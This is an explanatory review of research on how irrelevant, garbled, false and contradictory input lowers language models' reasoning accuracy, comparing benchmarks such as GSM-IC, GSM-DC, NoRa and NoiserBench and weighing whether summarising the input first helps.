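# How noisy and contradictory input affects language-model reasoning, and whether summarising it first helps

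## What counts as noisy input, contradictory input and an intermediate summary?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the core of this task as predicting a probability distribution over the words that could come next. The program picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The input combines the user's question with any documents supplied. Any word in it can change the probabilities of the next word, and nothing in the procedure labels some sentences as evidence and others as irrelevant text.

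Real input is often noisy or contradictory. A customer's complaint may wander off the point, or two web pages may give different dates for the same event. Researchers have asked how much worse models reason from such text, and whether it helps if the model first writes a tidier version, an intermediate summary, and reasons from that.

Much of this work concerns questions that take several steps to answer. A chain of thought is the text of those steps, which the model writes before its answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes eliciting one either by showing the model solved examples with the intermediate steps written out or by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. A reasoning model needs neither, because its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Hallucination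 Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more widely, to include hidden reasoning and tool use. It also warns that a displayed rationale is generated text and may not be a transcript of the computation behind the answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages from the web or a database, and the system adds them to the input alongside the question before the model answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way to supplement what a model knows without changing its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Any flaws in the retrieved passages also enter the input.

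### One small problem, spoiled in four ways

Pens cost $2 each and Ana buys six. She pays $12. The table shows what happens to that answer as the input gets worse.

| Change | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pens cost $2 each. Ana buys six. What does she pay? | $12 |
| Distractor | Pens cost $2 each. Ana buys six. Her brother owns three rulers. What does she pay? | $12 |
| Typos | Pesn cost $2 each. Ana byus six. Waht does she pay? | $12 |
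| False premise | Pens cost $2 each. Ana buys half a dozen. Since half a dozen is five, what does she pay? | $12, after correcting the premise |
| Contradiction | Pens cost $2 each. Pens cost $3 each. Ana buys six. What does she pay? | $12 or $18; the text cannot settle it |

Noisy input contains irrelevant or garbled material, such as unrelated facts, typos, stray symbols or shuffled sentences. The rulers and the misspellings in Ana's problem are both noise. A distractor is an added statement that leaves the correct answer unchanged. To build the GSM-IC test set, Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and checked by hand that it was acceptable English and did not affect the standard solution. They varied how distracting the sentence was by changing its topic, the names in it and the size of its number. Whether a sentence is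 a distractor depends on the question. If the question were how many rulers Ana's brother owns, the statements about pens would be distractors.

Input can be garbled mechanically. *ArithmAttack* (2025) inserted punctuation marks at random positions in arithmetic problems, in amounts equal to 10, 30 or 50% of the sentence's length, and left the words and numbers unchanged. That restriction matters because a typo is harmless noise only if a reader can undo it. A typo that changes $2 to $3 produces a legible problem with a different answer, and even a careful reader can't detect the error.

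A false premise is a single untrue claim that a question states or takes for granted. For example, a question might say that half a dozen is five and ask how much Ana pays for half a dozen items at $2 each. Arithmetic from the stated premise gives $10. The question still has a right answer, $12, because half a dozen is six, but the model has to use knowledge from outside the text to overrule the premise.

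Contradictory input contains statements that cannot all be true together. If it gives two prices for the same pen without indicating which is current, a sensible reply gives both totals or asks for the price. Some contradictions don't affect the answer. For example, Ana still owes $12 if two sentences disagree about the number of rulers. The statements "pens cost $2 last year" and "pens cost $3 now" can both be true, despite appearing to conflict, because they refer to different times.

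In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) check separately for false and contradictory input. Their method splits a query into minimal factual claims. A truth check F(a) returns 1 if claim a is factually incorrect, and a consistency check C(a, b) returns 1 if claims a and b are mutually inconsistent. The premise about half a dozen fails the truth check. The two pen prices fail the consistency check, although neither is false by any outside standard because the shop is invented. Wang and colleagues also add a category, the compound error, for queries with several faults, where finding one does not stop the others from misleading the model.

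Their consistency check compares claims in pairs, so it is narrower than the definition of contradictory input given above. Suppose the text gives a price of $2 per pen, a purchase of six pens, and a bill of $18 for the pens. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three, so a model that compares claims two at a time would pass the text as consistent.

### Conflicts between the input and what the model has learned

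Input can contradict itself or the model's own knowledge. Xu and colleagues call such disagreements knowledge conflicts and distinguish three kinds.

Inter-context conflict, another name for contradictory input, is a disagreement between passages in the input, as when two retrieved price lists put the pen at $2 and $3. Context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the input and what the model learned in training, as when the price list gives $3 but the training data all gave $2. Intra-memory conflict is a disagreement within the learned knowledge. For example, with no document in the input, the model answers $2 when asked "What does the pen cost?" and $3 when asked "How much is the pen?"

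*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this scheme to agents, which are systems in which a model acts through tools. It treats a clash between an agent's stored memories and its written skills as a special case of inter-context conflict.

The kind of conflict matters a good deal when cleaning up the input. If two passages disagree, both are in the input and can be compared. A context-memory conflict, in which the input disagrees with the model's learned knowledge, is harder to resolve because its cause determines which side to trust. Xu and colleagues name two main causes: the world has changed since training, in which case the text is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, or someone has planted misinformation, in which case the text is wrong. They conclude that blind faithfulness to either source is undesirable, and a rule such as "always follow the document"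 has this flaw. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) contrasts context-memory conflict, over which additional context gives some control, with conflict within learned knowledge. Rewriting the user's text cannot repair a conflict within learned knowledge, because the disagreement is not in the text.

### Untrue, unsupported, or badly worked out

*Conflicts in Texts* (2025) distinguishes knowledge conflicts from hallucinations because a knowledge conflict concerns the information a model has to work with, while a hallucination concerns the model's output. A hallucination is a confident statement by a model that is either untrue (a factual error) or unsupported by the text the model was working from (unfaithful).

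On clean input, unfaithfulness to the text and factual error tend to occur together, but on bad input a reply can have one fault without the other. Suppose the model accepts the false premise that half a dozen is five and replies that Ana pays $10. The reply is faithful to the text but factually wrong. If the model instead replies that half a dozen is six and Ana pays $12, it is correct but departs from the text. Scoring for faithfulness would therefore rank these two replies in the opposite order from scoring for truth.

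*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games. This was false by the time the paper was written, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a model has a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, it answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Huang and colleagues use "hallucination" for both kinds of error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes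 this disagreement and adopts the narrower definition. Hallucination rates from different research groups may therefore not be comparable.

Reasoning mistakes make the comparison even harder because papers classify them differently. A model that has the right price and number of pens but writes that six times two is fourteen has made an arithmetic error without inventing any facts about the pens or Ana. Yet Huang and colleagues list a very similar error, going from 2x = 8 to x = 3, as a faithfulness hallucination of the subtype "logical inconsistency". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "logic-based hallucination" for output whose content may be correct but whose inferences are not. Yu and colleagues record an unsupported premise and an invalid inference in separate fields, even when both lead to the same wrong answer.

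Recording hallucinations and reasoning mistakes separately is more useful here. Suppose the model answers $18 in the version with the rulers. It may have written that Ana buys nine pens, which is unfaithful. Or it may have reported every fact correctly and then added three rulers to six pens before multiplying by two, which is a reasoning mistake. If every reasoning mistake counts as a hallucination, any distractor that lowers accuracy also raises hallucination by definition. A correct answer can also follow from unsupported reasoning, as Yu and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that the model avoided hallucination. Bang and colleagues list input that is not self-consistent among the potential sources of hallucination, but showing that it has this effect requires checking the model's statements, not just counting its right answers.

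### Summarising first, in symbols

Write M for the model, x for the input text, q for the question and y for the answer. Ordinarily the model answers in one go:

y ~ M(x, q)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", since the same model can produce different answers on different runs. The proposed remedy adds a step in which the model, under an instruction to summarise, writes an intermediate summary s, a shorter or cleaner version of the input:

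s ~ M_sum(x, q)

It then answers in one of two ways:

- replacing: y ~ M(s, q)
- appending: y ~ M(x, s, q)

Replacing removes the original text before the model answers. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) describes a method that works this way. Appending gives the model both the original and the summary.

If the summary s replaces the input, the input can affect the answer only through s. If s leaves out the word "six", the second step can only guess it. Appending s to the input leaves the brother's rulers in the text, where they can still cause any error they caused before. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe both risks, and neither method avoids both.

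Because the summarising step includes q, s is a question-conditioned summary, which keeps only the information needed to answer the question. For the distractor version, s would be "Pens cost $2 each. Ana buys six." Without q, the model has to predict which facts will matter, and it could reasonably keep the rulers or, worse, leave out the price.

A good summary is harder to define when the input is contradictory. An instruction to write a clean, consistent account of a text with two prices pushes the model to choose one. If it picks $2 and the summary replaces the original, the second step receives a problem with a single correct answer, and the reply of $12 doesn't mention the disagreement. A summary could instead report the conflict ("the text gives two prices, $2 and $3"), which preserves what the reader needs to know but isn't the clean, consistent account the instruction asked for.

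A summary is also model output, so it can contain hallucinations. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a model summarises this as "the mountain ranges of central Africa". An answer drawn from that summary would be faithful to the summary but not to the original passage. Researchers who claim that summarising reduces unfaithfulness therefore have to specify which of the two texts they checked the answer against.

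An intermediate summary overlaps somewhat with chain of thought, because a model may begin its reasoning by restating the problem in cleaner terms. This is an informal way of appending a summary, since the original text remains in the context. Replacing the input with a summary is different because it removes the original text.

### Why accuracy on clean input belongs beside every other figure

*ArithmAttack* reports the accuracy of eight models on a standard set of arithmetic word problems, with and without added punctuation. With the most punctuation added, the models listed as Mistral and Gemma2 scored about the same, at 36.39% and 35.63%. On the clean problems, they scored 42.07% and 49.65%. The punctuation therefore lowered Mistral's accuracy by about 6 percentage points and Gemma2's by about 14, a difference that can't be seen from the noisy scores alone.

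Shi and colleagues handle this with normalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the problems with distractors divided by accuracy on the clean ones. On their 100 clean problems, the older OpenAI model code-davinci-002 got 95% right with a worked example that included a chain of thought, but 44% with only the step-by-step instruction, so raw scores on the harder problems would have reflected the prompt as much as the distractors. The ratio can differ widely between models that lose a similar number of percentage points. In *ArithmAttack*, a weak model, Zephyr, fell from 23.27% to 10.08%. That loss of about 13 points is close to Gemma2's, but Zephyr kept only 43% of its clean accuracy and Gemma2 kept 72%. Readers can calculate either measure from the two raw accuracies.

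Accuracy on clean input matters even more when testing a remedy, because a remedy can narrow the gap between clean and noisy accuracy by making the model worse at clean problems. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) reports an example with Claude-3 Sonnet. On the paper's more complex word problems, with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 87.96% on clean versions and 68.80% on versions with irrelevant numbers. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 78.89% on the versions with irrelevant numbers but fell to 82.40% on the clean ones. The gap shrank from about 19 points to under 4, and roughly a third of that reduction came from the lower clean score. A fair test of summarising would therefore also run the summary step on clean input, because most users' questions may need no cleaning, and summarising those can only add computation and risk.

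The ordinary accuracy score doesn't work for contradictory input, because it requires one right answer and the question about the pen with two prices has none. Wang and colleagues therefore score replies to faulty queries on a five-point scale, which runs from accepting the false claims to identifying the error, refuting it and answering accurately. Replies that ignore the error and replies that correct it but leave the question unanswered get separate grades.

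## How much does noisy input reduce reasoning accuracy?

Noisy input reduces accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 50 points, depending mostly on the content of the added text. When some models have the right document, adding fourteen random ones makes almost no difference to their accuracy. In one set of arithmetic problems, a single irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Documents that support a wrong answer reduce accuracy the most. Most of these experiments measured accuracy without checking for hallucination, and most used small or older models.

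### One irrelevant sentence in a school arithmetic problem

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on GSM-IC, a set of maths problems that each include one irrelevant sentence, such as one giving someone's shoe size. They started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, used templates to generate about 58,000 variants, and tested the models on 4,000 of these. With one worked example and a chain of thought, code-davinci-002 answered 95.0% of the original problems correctly but only 72.4% of the variants, while text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. Both models are long out of date, but later experiments borrowed the design.

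In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The distractor is a sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With this added, code-davinci-002 multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. Its calculation didn't use the number ten, but it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months. When the prompt told it to break the problem into smaller questions first, a method called least-to-most prompting, it wrote that Maria buys a new bar every ten months and answered $960. Accuracy counts both answers as wrong, although the statement about ten months is a hallucination and the $96 answer looks more like a reasoning mistake.

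Distractors reduced accuracy more when they seemed relevant to the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it was on a different one. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned a character's relative or neighbour (68.3%) than when it mentioned a stranger (76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a similar result from another test set, GSM-Plus, where on-topic but unnecessary sentences significantly reduced even the larger models' performance.

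Two simple remedies helped. Adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy on the variants from 72.4% to 77.8%. It made little difference on a broader set of clean problems (60.3% without it, 58.8% with it). Self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of thought and the most common final answer is chosen, helped more. With 20 samples per problem, accuracy reached 88.1% on the variants and 96.0% on the clean problems, so the gap shrank from about 23 points to 8. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could nearly always get past the distractor, but not reliably.

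Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved in every tested variant. It solved 6 with an ordinary chain of thought and 45 with the best combination, least-to-most prompting with self-consistency. This measure is strict, because each problem had about 40 variants and a single wrong answer meant the problem didn't count. Still, it is a better guide than average accuracy for someone who needs the same answer whatever irrelevant text is added to a question.

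GSM-IC uses only problems that at least one prompting method had already solved. A few of those successes may have been lucky, so even a harmless rewording might have lowered the score. GSM-IC has no harmlessly reworded versions to compare against. Accuracy still fell by 8 points with self-consistency, which depends less on one lucky attempt because it takes the majority of 20 answers.

A prompt that improves accuracy on ordinary problems may not improve it on problems with distractors. When Shi and colleagues used four worked examples instead of one, accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 60.3% to 66.3%, but accuracy on the longer problems with distractors fell from 70.8% to 69.4%. When both prompts also included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, using four examples instead of one lowered accuracy on those longer problems from 76.0% to 70.6%.

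### Separating wrong paths from wrong sums

You can't tell from a wrong final answer whether the model used an irrelevant fact or just miscalculated. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test set built from graphs, to tell these errors apart. Each point in a graph is a quantity, and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. In the pen problem, arrows would run from the price and the number of pens to Ana's bill. The program that writes the problems picks the path leading to the answer, then attaches extra quantities that the path doesn't need. One might be the number of rulers Ana's brother owns, given as three fewer than the number of pens Ana owns. The number of rulers depends on the number of pens but isn't needed to work out the bill.

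Because the program has the correct path, it can check a written solution line by line. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every necessary dependency and no extraneous quantities, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. For both measures, failing any requirement on a single line fails the whole solution. A third score depends only on the final answer.

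Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The models were Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All six got worse as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These two are the strongest models in any of the experiments described here, but neither is a leading model in 2026.

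These scores aren't comparable with the much higher ones on GSM-IC, because GSM-DC fails a solution for any flawed step and its problems consist of stiff, templated sentences about the number of supermarkets on various campuses. It also uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 4 × 4 gives 1. Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format that the models learned from five worked examples, but with only five possible answers, a guess also has a one-in-five chance of being right. Every problem in these prompting experiments had at least one distractor, so the results show how accuracy changes as noise increases, but not how far it falls from a noise-free baseline.

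Yang and colleagues also found that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps. They describe the error rate E with m distractors as roughly a power law:

E ∝ m^δ

A larger exponent δ means that errors grow faster as distractors are added. The estimates for Grok-3-Beta are about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the model's step accuracy. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors should multiply errors by almost four, but Grok-3-Beta's step error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The steeper decline on longer problems may well be real, but the exponent is not useful for predicting the error rate.

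Yang and colleagues separate path errors from arithmetic errors most clearly, using a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that they trained themselves. After training on clean problems only, the model reached a step accuracy of 82% on clean problems of up to 15 steps and 36% on problems with distractors. Its path accuracy on the problems with distractors was 41%, so about 59% of solutions took a wrong path, while only 5% took the right path but got the arithmetic wrong. Choosing the wrong calculations therefore caused far more errors than doing them incorrectly, although distractors also affected the arithmetic, as Yang and colleagues emphasise.

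Training on problems with many distractors almost closed the gap. The same model then scored 78% with distractors and 82% without. Training on only a few distractors per problem worked less well and cut accuracy on problems without distractors to 67%. None of this training helped much with problems longer than those the model was trained on. Even the best version scored only 19% on these longer problems with distractors and 20% without, so length reduced accuracy more than distractors did. A search procedure that scored partial solutions and kept the most promising ones raised accuracy on the longer problems with distractors from 19% to 24%.

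### Faulty steps in the worked examples

Noise can also enter through the worked examples that show a model how to solve a problem. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, kept the questions and final answers in such examples correct but altered the steps between them. In their test set, NoRa, some examples contain irrelevant steps, such as a list of the five oceans in the middle of an explanation of base-9 addition. Others contain inaccurate steps, such as a sum that doesn't hold in base 9. The question the model has to answer is always free of noise.

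The main results are for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, with three worked examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points with irrelevant steps and by 2.2 to 40.4 points with inaccurate ones. The largest drop was on base-9 addition, from 46.4% to 6.0%, a relative loss of 87%. The table gives accuracy with clean examples and with the highest amount of each kind of noise.

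| Task | Clean examples | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Turning commands into action sequences of the same length as the examples | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| Turning commands into longer sequences | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Working out family relationships | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

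Self-consistency was much less useful here than on GSM-IC. In base 9, it raised accuracy from 26.6% to 36.2% with the noisiest irrelevant steps, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with the noisiest inaccurate steps. A likely reason is that voting cancels out mistakes that differ between attempts, but if the examples teach the model a wrong step, it may repeat that step in most attempts, so the wrong answer gets the most votes. Asking the model to correct its own response lowered accuracy on most of the tasks. In base 9, it cut accuracy to 24.3% even when the examples were clean.

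Zhou and colleagues proposed contrastive denoising, a method that requires someone to supply one worked example known to be clean. The model rewrites each noisy explanation by comparing it with this example, and the method selects among the rewritten versions. The model then solves the test question several times, and the method chooses the final answer by vote. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.8% in accuracy over the unaided model. This gain comes from the rewriting, the voting and the clean example together, so it doesn't show how much rewriting alone would help. It does suggest that a model cleans up text better when it has something reliable to compare it with.

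In one experiment, however, noisy input improved accuracy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, changed the numbers in two worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and from 47.8% to 50.6% on a harder set. They compare the effect to adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately corrupted data, although corrupted examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters.

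The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 could already do school arithmetic, and in this experiment it wrote a program that a computer then ran, so the examples mainly had to show what form the answer should take. In base 9, it relied on the examples for the method. If so, errors in an example do the most harm when the model has no other source for the method.

### Does noise sometimes help?

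Cuconasu and Maarek (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that some noise can be useful, which would make cleaning up the input a doubtful idea. Retrieved documents that ranked highly but didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy, but adding random documents raised it by up to 35%.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The questions came from Google searches, and the model received a document containing the answer, with random Wikipedia passages placed before it. Under the original conditions, adding random passages again raised accuracy, from 56.5% to 58.7% for Llama2 with 14 passages and from 18.1% to 26.8% for an older model, MPT, with six. No gain under these conditions exceeded 10 percentage points, so the 35% must be a relative figure.

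The original conditions were unusual, though. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The system cut off every reply after 15 tokens. It also gave chat models the text without the formatting used in their training. A model could therefore fail even when the prompt contained the right document, because its reply was cut off or because it replied "NO-RES".

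Adding twelve random documents to the correct one raised Llama3's accuracy from 14.6% to 68.7%. With the correct document alone, 73.6% of its replies contained blanks and placeholder text such as "extract max 5 tokens" instead of an answer. The random documents contained no information about the question, but they raised accuracy by making this failure less common.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the refusal option from the instruction. The table compares the models' accuracy with no random documents and with 14. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran at full numerical precision, which is why Llama2's figures differ slightly from those above.

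| Model | Original prompt, 0 → 14 random documents | Revised prompt, 0 → 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, every model scored higher overall and none benefited from the random documents, which lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. With a different rewording, only Qwen2.5 still benefited, rising from 76.1% to 78.4%, while Llama2 fell from 77.3% to 72.3%. Most of the reported benefit was therefore an effect of formatting. This is also a reason for caution about experiments that find harm from noise under a single prompt, because changing the prompt moved most of these scores far more than adding the documents did.

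In the reproduction under the original conditions, adding one document that was on topic but lacked the answer cut Llama2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, even with the correct document right next to the question. This agrees with the finding on GSM-IC that on-topic distractors do more harm than off-topic ones. However, Mazuryk and colleagues tested their improved prompts only with random documents, so the original prompt may account for part of this loss.

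*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) found no clear difference in harm between related and unrelated documents. Adding documents at any level of similarity to the question lowered Mistral's scores on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. In one condition, correctness fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Citation recall, a measure of how much of the answer its cited documents support, fell from 65.4% to 56.8%. This is one of the few results that bear on unfaithfulness as well as accuracy. Longer answers give a model more chances to pick up something irrelevant, which may be why even unrelated documents did harm.

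### Scrambled sentences and false documents

Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of retrieval noise with a benchmark, NoiserBench. The four options for each question are the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". The model receives a document that supports the right answer, along with some kind of noise. With the supporting document and no noise, Llama3-8B averaged 86.6% accuracy across seven sets of questions and Qwen2-7B averaged 86.5%.

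Spelling mistakes lowered both models' accuracy by about 2.6 points. On-topic documents without the answer lowered it by 1.2 and 2.8 points, far less than in the experiments with Llama2. Choosing from four options is probably easier than finding the answer in the text, because the options rule out most of what such a document might suggest. Meaningless strings of words, such as "history transform cover managed that hand black", raised accuracy by 3.3 and 1.7 points. Wu and colleagues call this beneficial noise.

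Wu and colleagues report a larger benefit from scrambled words on one set of 300 questions, where the average for eight models rose from 72.2% to 79.7%. Most of that gain comes from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points, or about seven questions each. Llama2-13B's initial score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though it had the right document. That looks like trouble with the answer format, much like Llama3's blanks. Mazuryk's group did not test scrambled words, so this explanation remains a guess for NoiserBench. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise leads to more standard answer formats, but their manual comparison found only a slight difference. On average, 26 answers in 100 were better formatted with the noise and 23 without it.

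Wu and colleagues also class off-topic documents as beneficial, but on the same 300 questions these documents lowered the eight models' average accuracy from 72.2% to 62.3%. Vicuna-13B fell from 80.3% to 52.0%, while Llama3-70B stayed level. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at ignoring such text. That fits these two models, but the much smaller Llama3-8B also handled it well, so size can't be the whole explanation.

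False documents reduced accuracy far more than any of the inputs described above. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write realistic evidence for a wrong answer and supplied it alongside the correct document. Average accuracy fell by 41 points for Llama3-8B, to 45.6%, and by 52.5 points for Qwen2-7B, to 34.0%. Both models scored higher with no documents at all, at 51.6% and 43.0%. Strictly speaking, this input is contradictory rather than noisy. A filter that removes irrelevant text wouldn't remove the false document, because it is as relevant to the question as the true one.

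### Errors on facts that the model knows

A model's own writing can also interfere with its reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model misstates a fact during a chain of thought but gets it right when asked separately. Unlike most work on noise, this study examined the model's statements as well as its answers.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered 2,500 questions. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, graded the answers and located the error in each wrong solution. If the error was a false statement of fact, the larger model turned it into a separate question, which the small model then answered without the original text. A correct reply meant that the small model could supply the fact and that the surrounding text had caused the error. Such errors occurred in 22.8% of all questions, or about two-thirds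 of those answered wrongly. Missing knowledge caused errors in 3.8% of the questions, and conflicts with the earlier context caused errors in 7.1%. When another large model, GPT-OSS-120B, repeated the grading, the 22.8% figure fell to 21.0%.

Some of the correct replies to the separate question may be due to the model getting a second attempt, or to a stronger model having phrased the question clearly, rather than to the absence of the earlier text. Having the model redo the same step several times in the original context would show how often it gets the step right with that text still present. The experiment also doesn't separate the length of the context from its content, so it doesn't establish that models forget facts simply because their chains of thought get longer.

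Hu and colleagues also tried training the model to reduce these errors. They rewarded reasoning steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same question, on the grounds that a slip on a known fact should not recur every time. After training, errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of questions, and correct answers rose from 66.3% to 72.2%.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues returned to noise in the question itself. They instructed Qwen3-235B to add irrelevant conditions to mathematical problems without changing the solution or answer. They compared the Instruct model with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model of the same size, and measured only accuracy.

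| Problem set | Instruct, clean → noisy | Thinking, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.7% → 75.1% | 94.8% → 81.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.0% → 71.2% | 86.2% → 80.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 59.6% → 51.2% | 63.9% → 57.7% |

The reasoning model was more accurate than the Instruct model throughout, but noise lowered its score by almost as many points. On GSM8K, it did worse on noisy problems than the Instruct model did on clean ones. These losses are overestimates if the model that wrote the additions sometimes changed the correct answer by accident. Shi and colleagues avoided that risk by checking their sentences by hand.

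The biggest losses were on GSM8K, the easiest of the three sets, whereas Yang and colleagues found that distractors do more harm in problems that need more steps. Both results can be right, because their benchmark, GSM-DC, varies the number of steps while keeping the style of problem the same. GSM8K and MATH-500 differ in almost every way. For example, an irrelevant condition may be easier to spot in an algebra problem than in a story about shopping, where many extra purchases would be plausible.

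## What do models do when their input is false or contradicts itself?

Models usually go along with a false claim in their input unless someone tells them to look for errors. When passages disagree, they tend to favour whichever comes first. An instruction to check the input makes them object far more often, though many of their corrections are wrong. Accuracy scores miss much of this, because a model can give the right answer without mentioning the error. Several experiments below therefore also examine what the model wrote before its answer.

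### Six ways to respond

The right response depends on what is wrong with the input. The table uses the earlier example of Ana, who buys six pens at $2 each. The faulty versions of her problem contain a false statement (that half a dozen is five), a contradiction (a second price of $3), or a gap (no price).

| Response | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the claim | "Half a dozen is five, so she pays $10." | The user is setting up a hypothetical |
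| Silently pick one side | "She pays $12," with no mention of the $3 price | Rarely, and only if the text shows which price applies |
| Blend both | "Pens cost about $2.50, so she pays $15." | The statements are compatible, for example because one is just more detailed |
| Report the conflict | "The text gives two prices, so she pays $12 or $18." | Nothing available settles the matter |
| Correct the claim | "Half a dozen is six, so she pays $12." | The model has good reason to think the claim is false |
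| Decline or ask | "What does a pen cost?" | The answer depends on a missing fact |

Users sometimes want the model to adopt a false claim. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, give the example of a world that counts in base 8, where 7 + 1 = 10 is true. In a pupil's ordinary homework, the same equation would be a mistake. The model needs context beyond the equation to work out which situation it is in.

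Merging accurate sources can produce a hallucination. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an item with two passages about different men named Peter Cusack. One is a musician based at a London college, and the other played rugby league for the Sydney Roosters. A merged answer would describe a single man with both careers, who doesn't exist even though each detail has a source. Merging is correct in some of the dataset's medical cases, where one line of reasoning names a broad syndrome and another names the specific pathogen responsible.

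### False equations in mathematical questions

Feng's group studied what happens when a user supplies faulty working along with a question. They took 400 questions, 100 from each of four mathematics datasets, and had GPT-4 write correct equations for solving them. They kept only questions that GPT-4 answered correctly and whose solutions had at least five steps. GPT-4o-mini then added errors to the equations, following rules modelled on human mistakes, by changing a number, replacing one operation with another, or swapping the terms in an expression. The researchers gave the tested model these equations, told it that it could use them to solve the problem, and then asked the original question.

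One question asks for the fiftieth term of an arithmetic sequence whose second term is 2 and ninth term is 30. If a is the first term and d is the step between terms, the second term is a + d and the ninth is a + 8d, so the fiftieth is 194. The spoiled equations instead give the second term as a − d and the ninth as a × 8d.

A model might fail a question like this even without the false equations, so Feng and colleagues scored each model only on questions it had already solved once without them. Accuracy on these questions is still below 100% without the false equations, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The table compares accuracy under four conditions.

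| Model | No false equations | False equations, no warning | Told to correct errors | Told to follow the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 32.6% |
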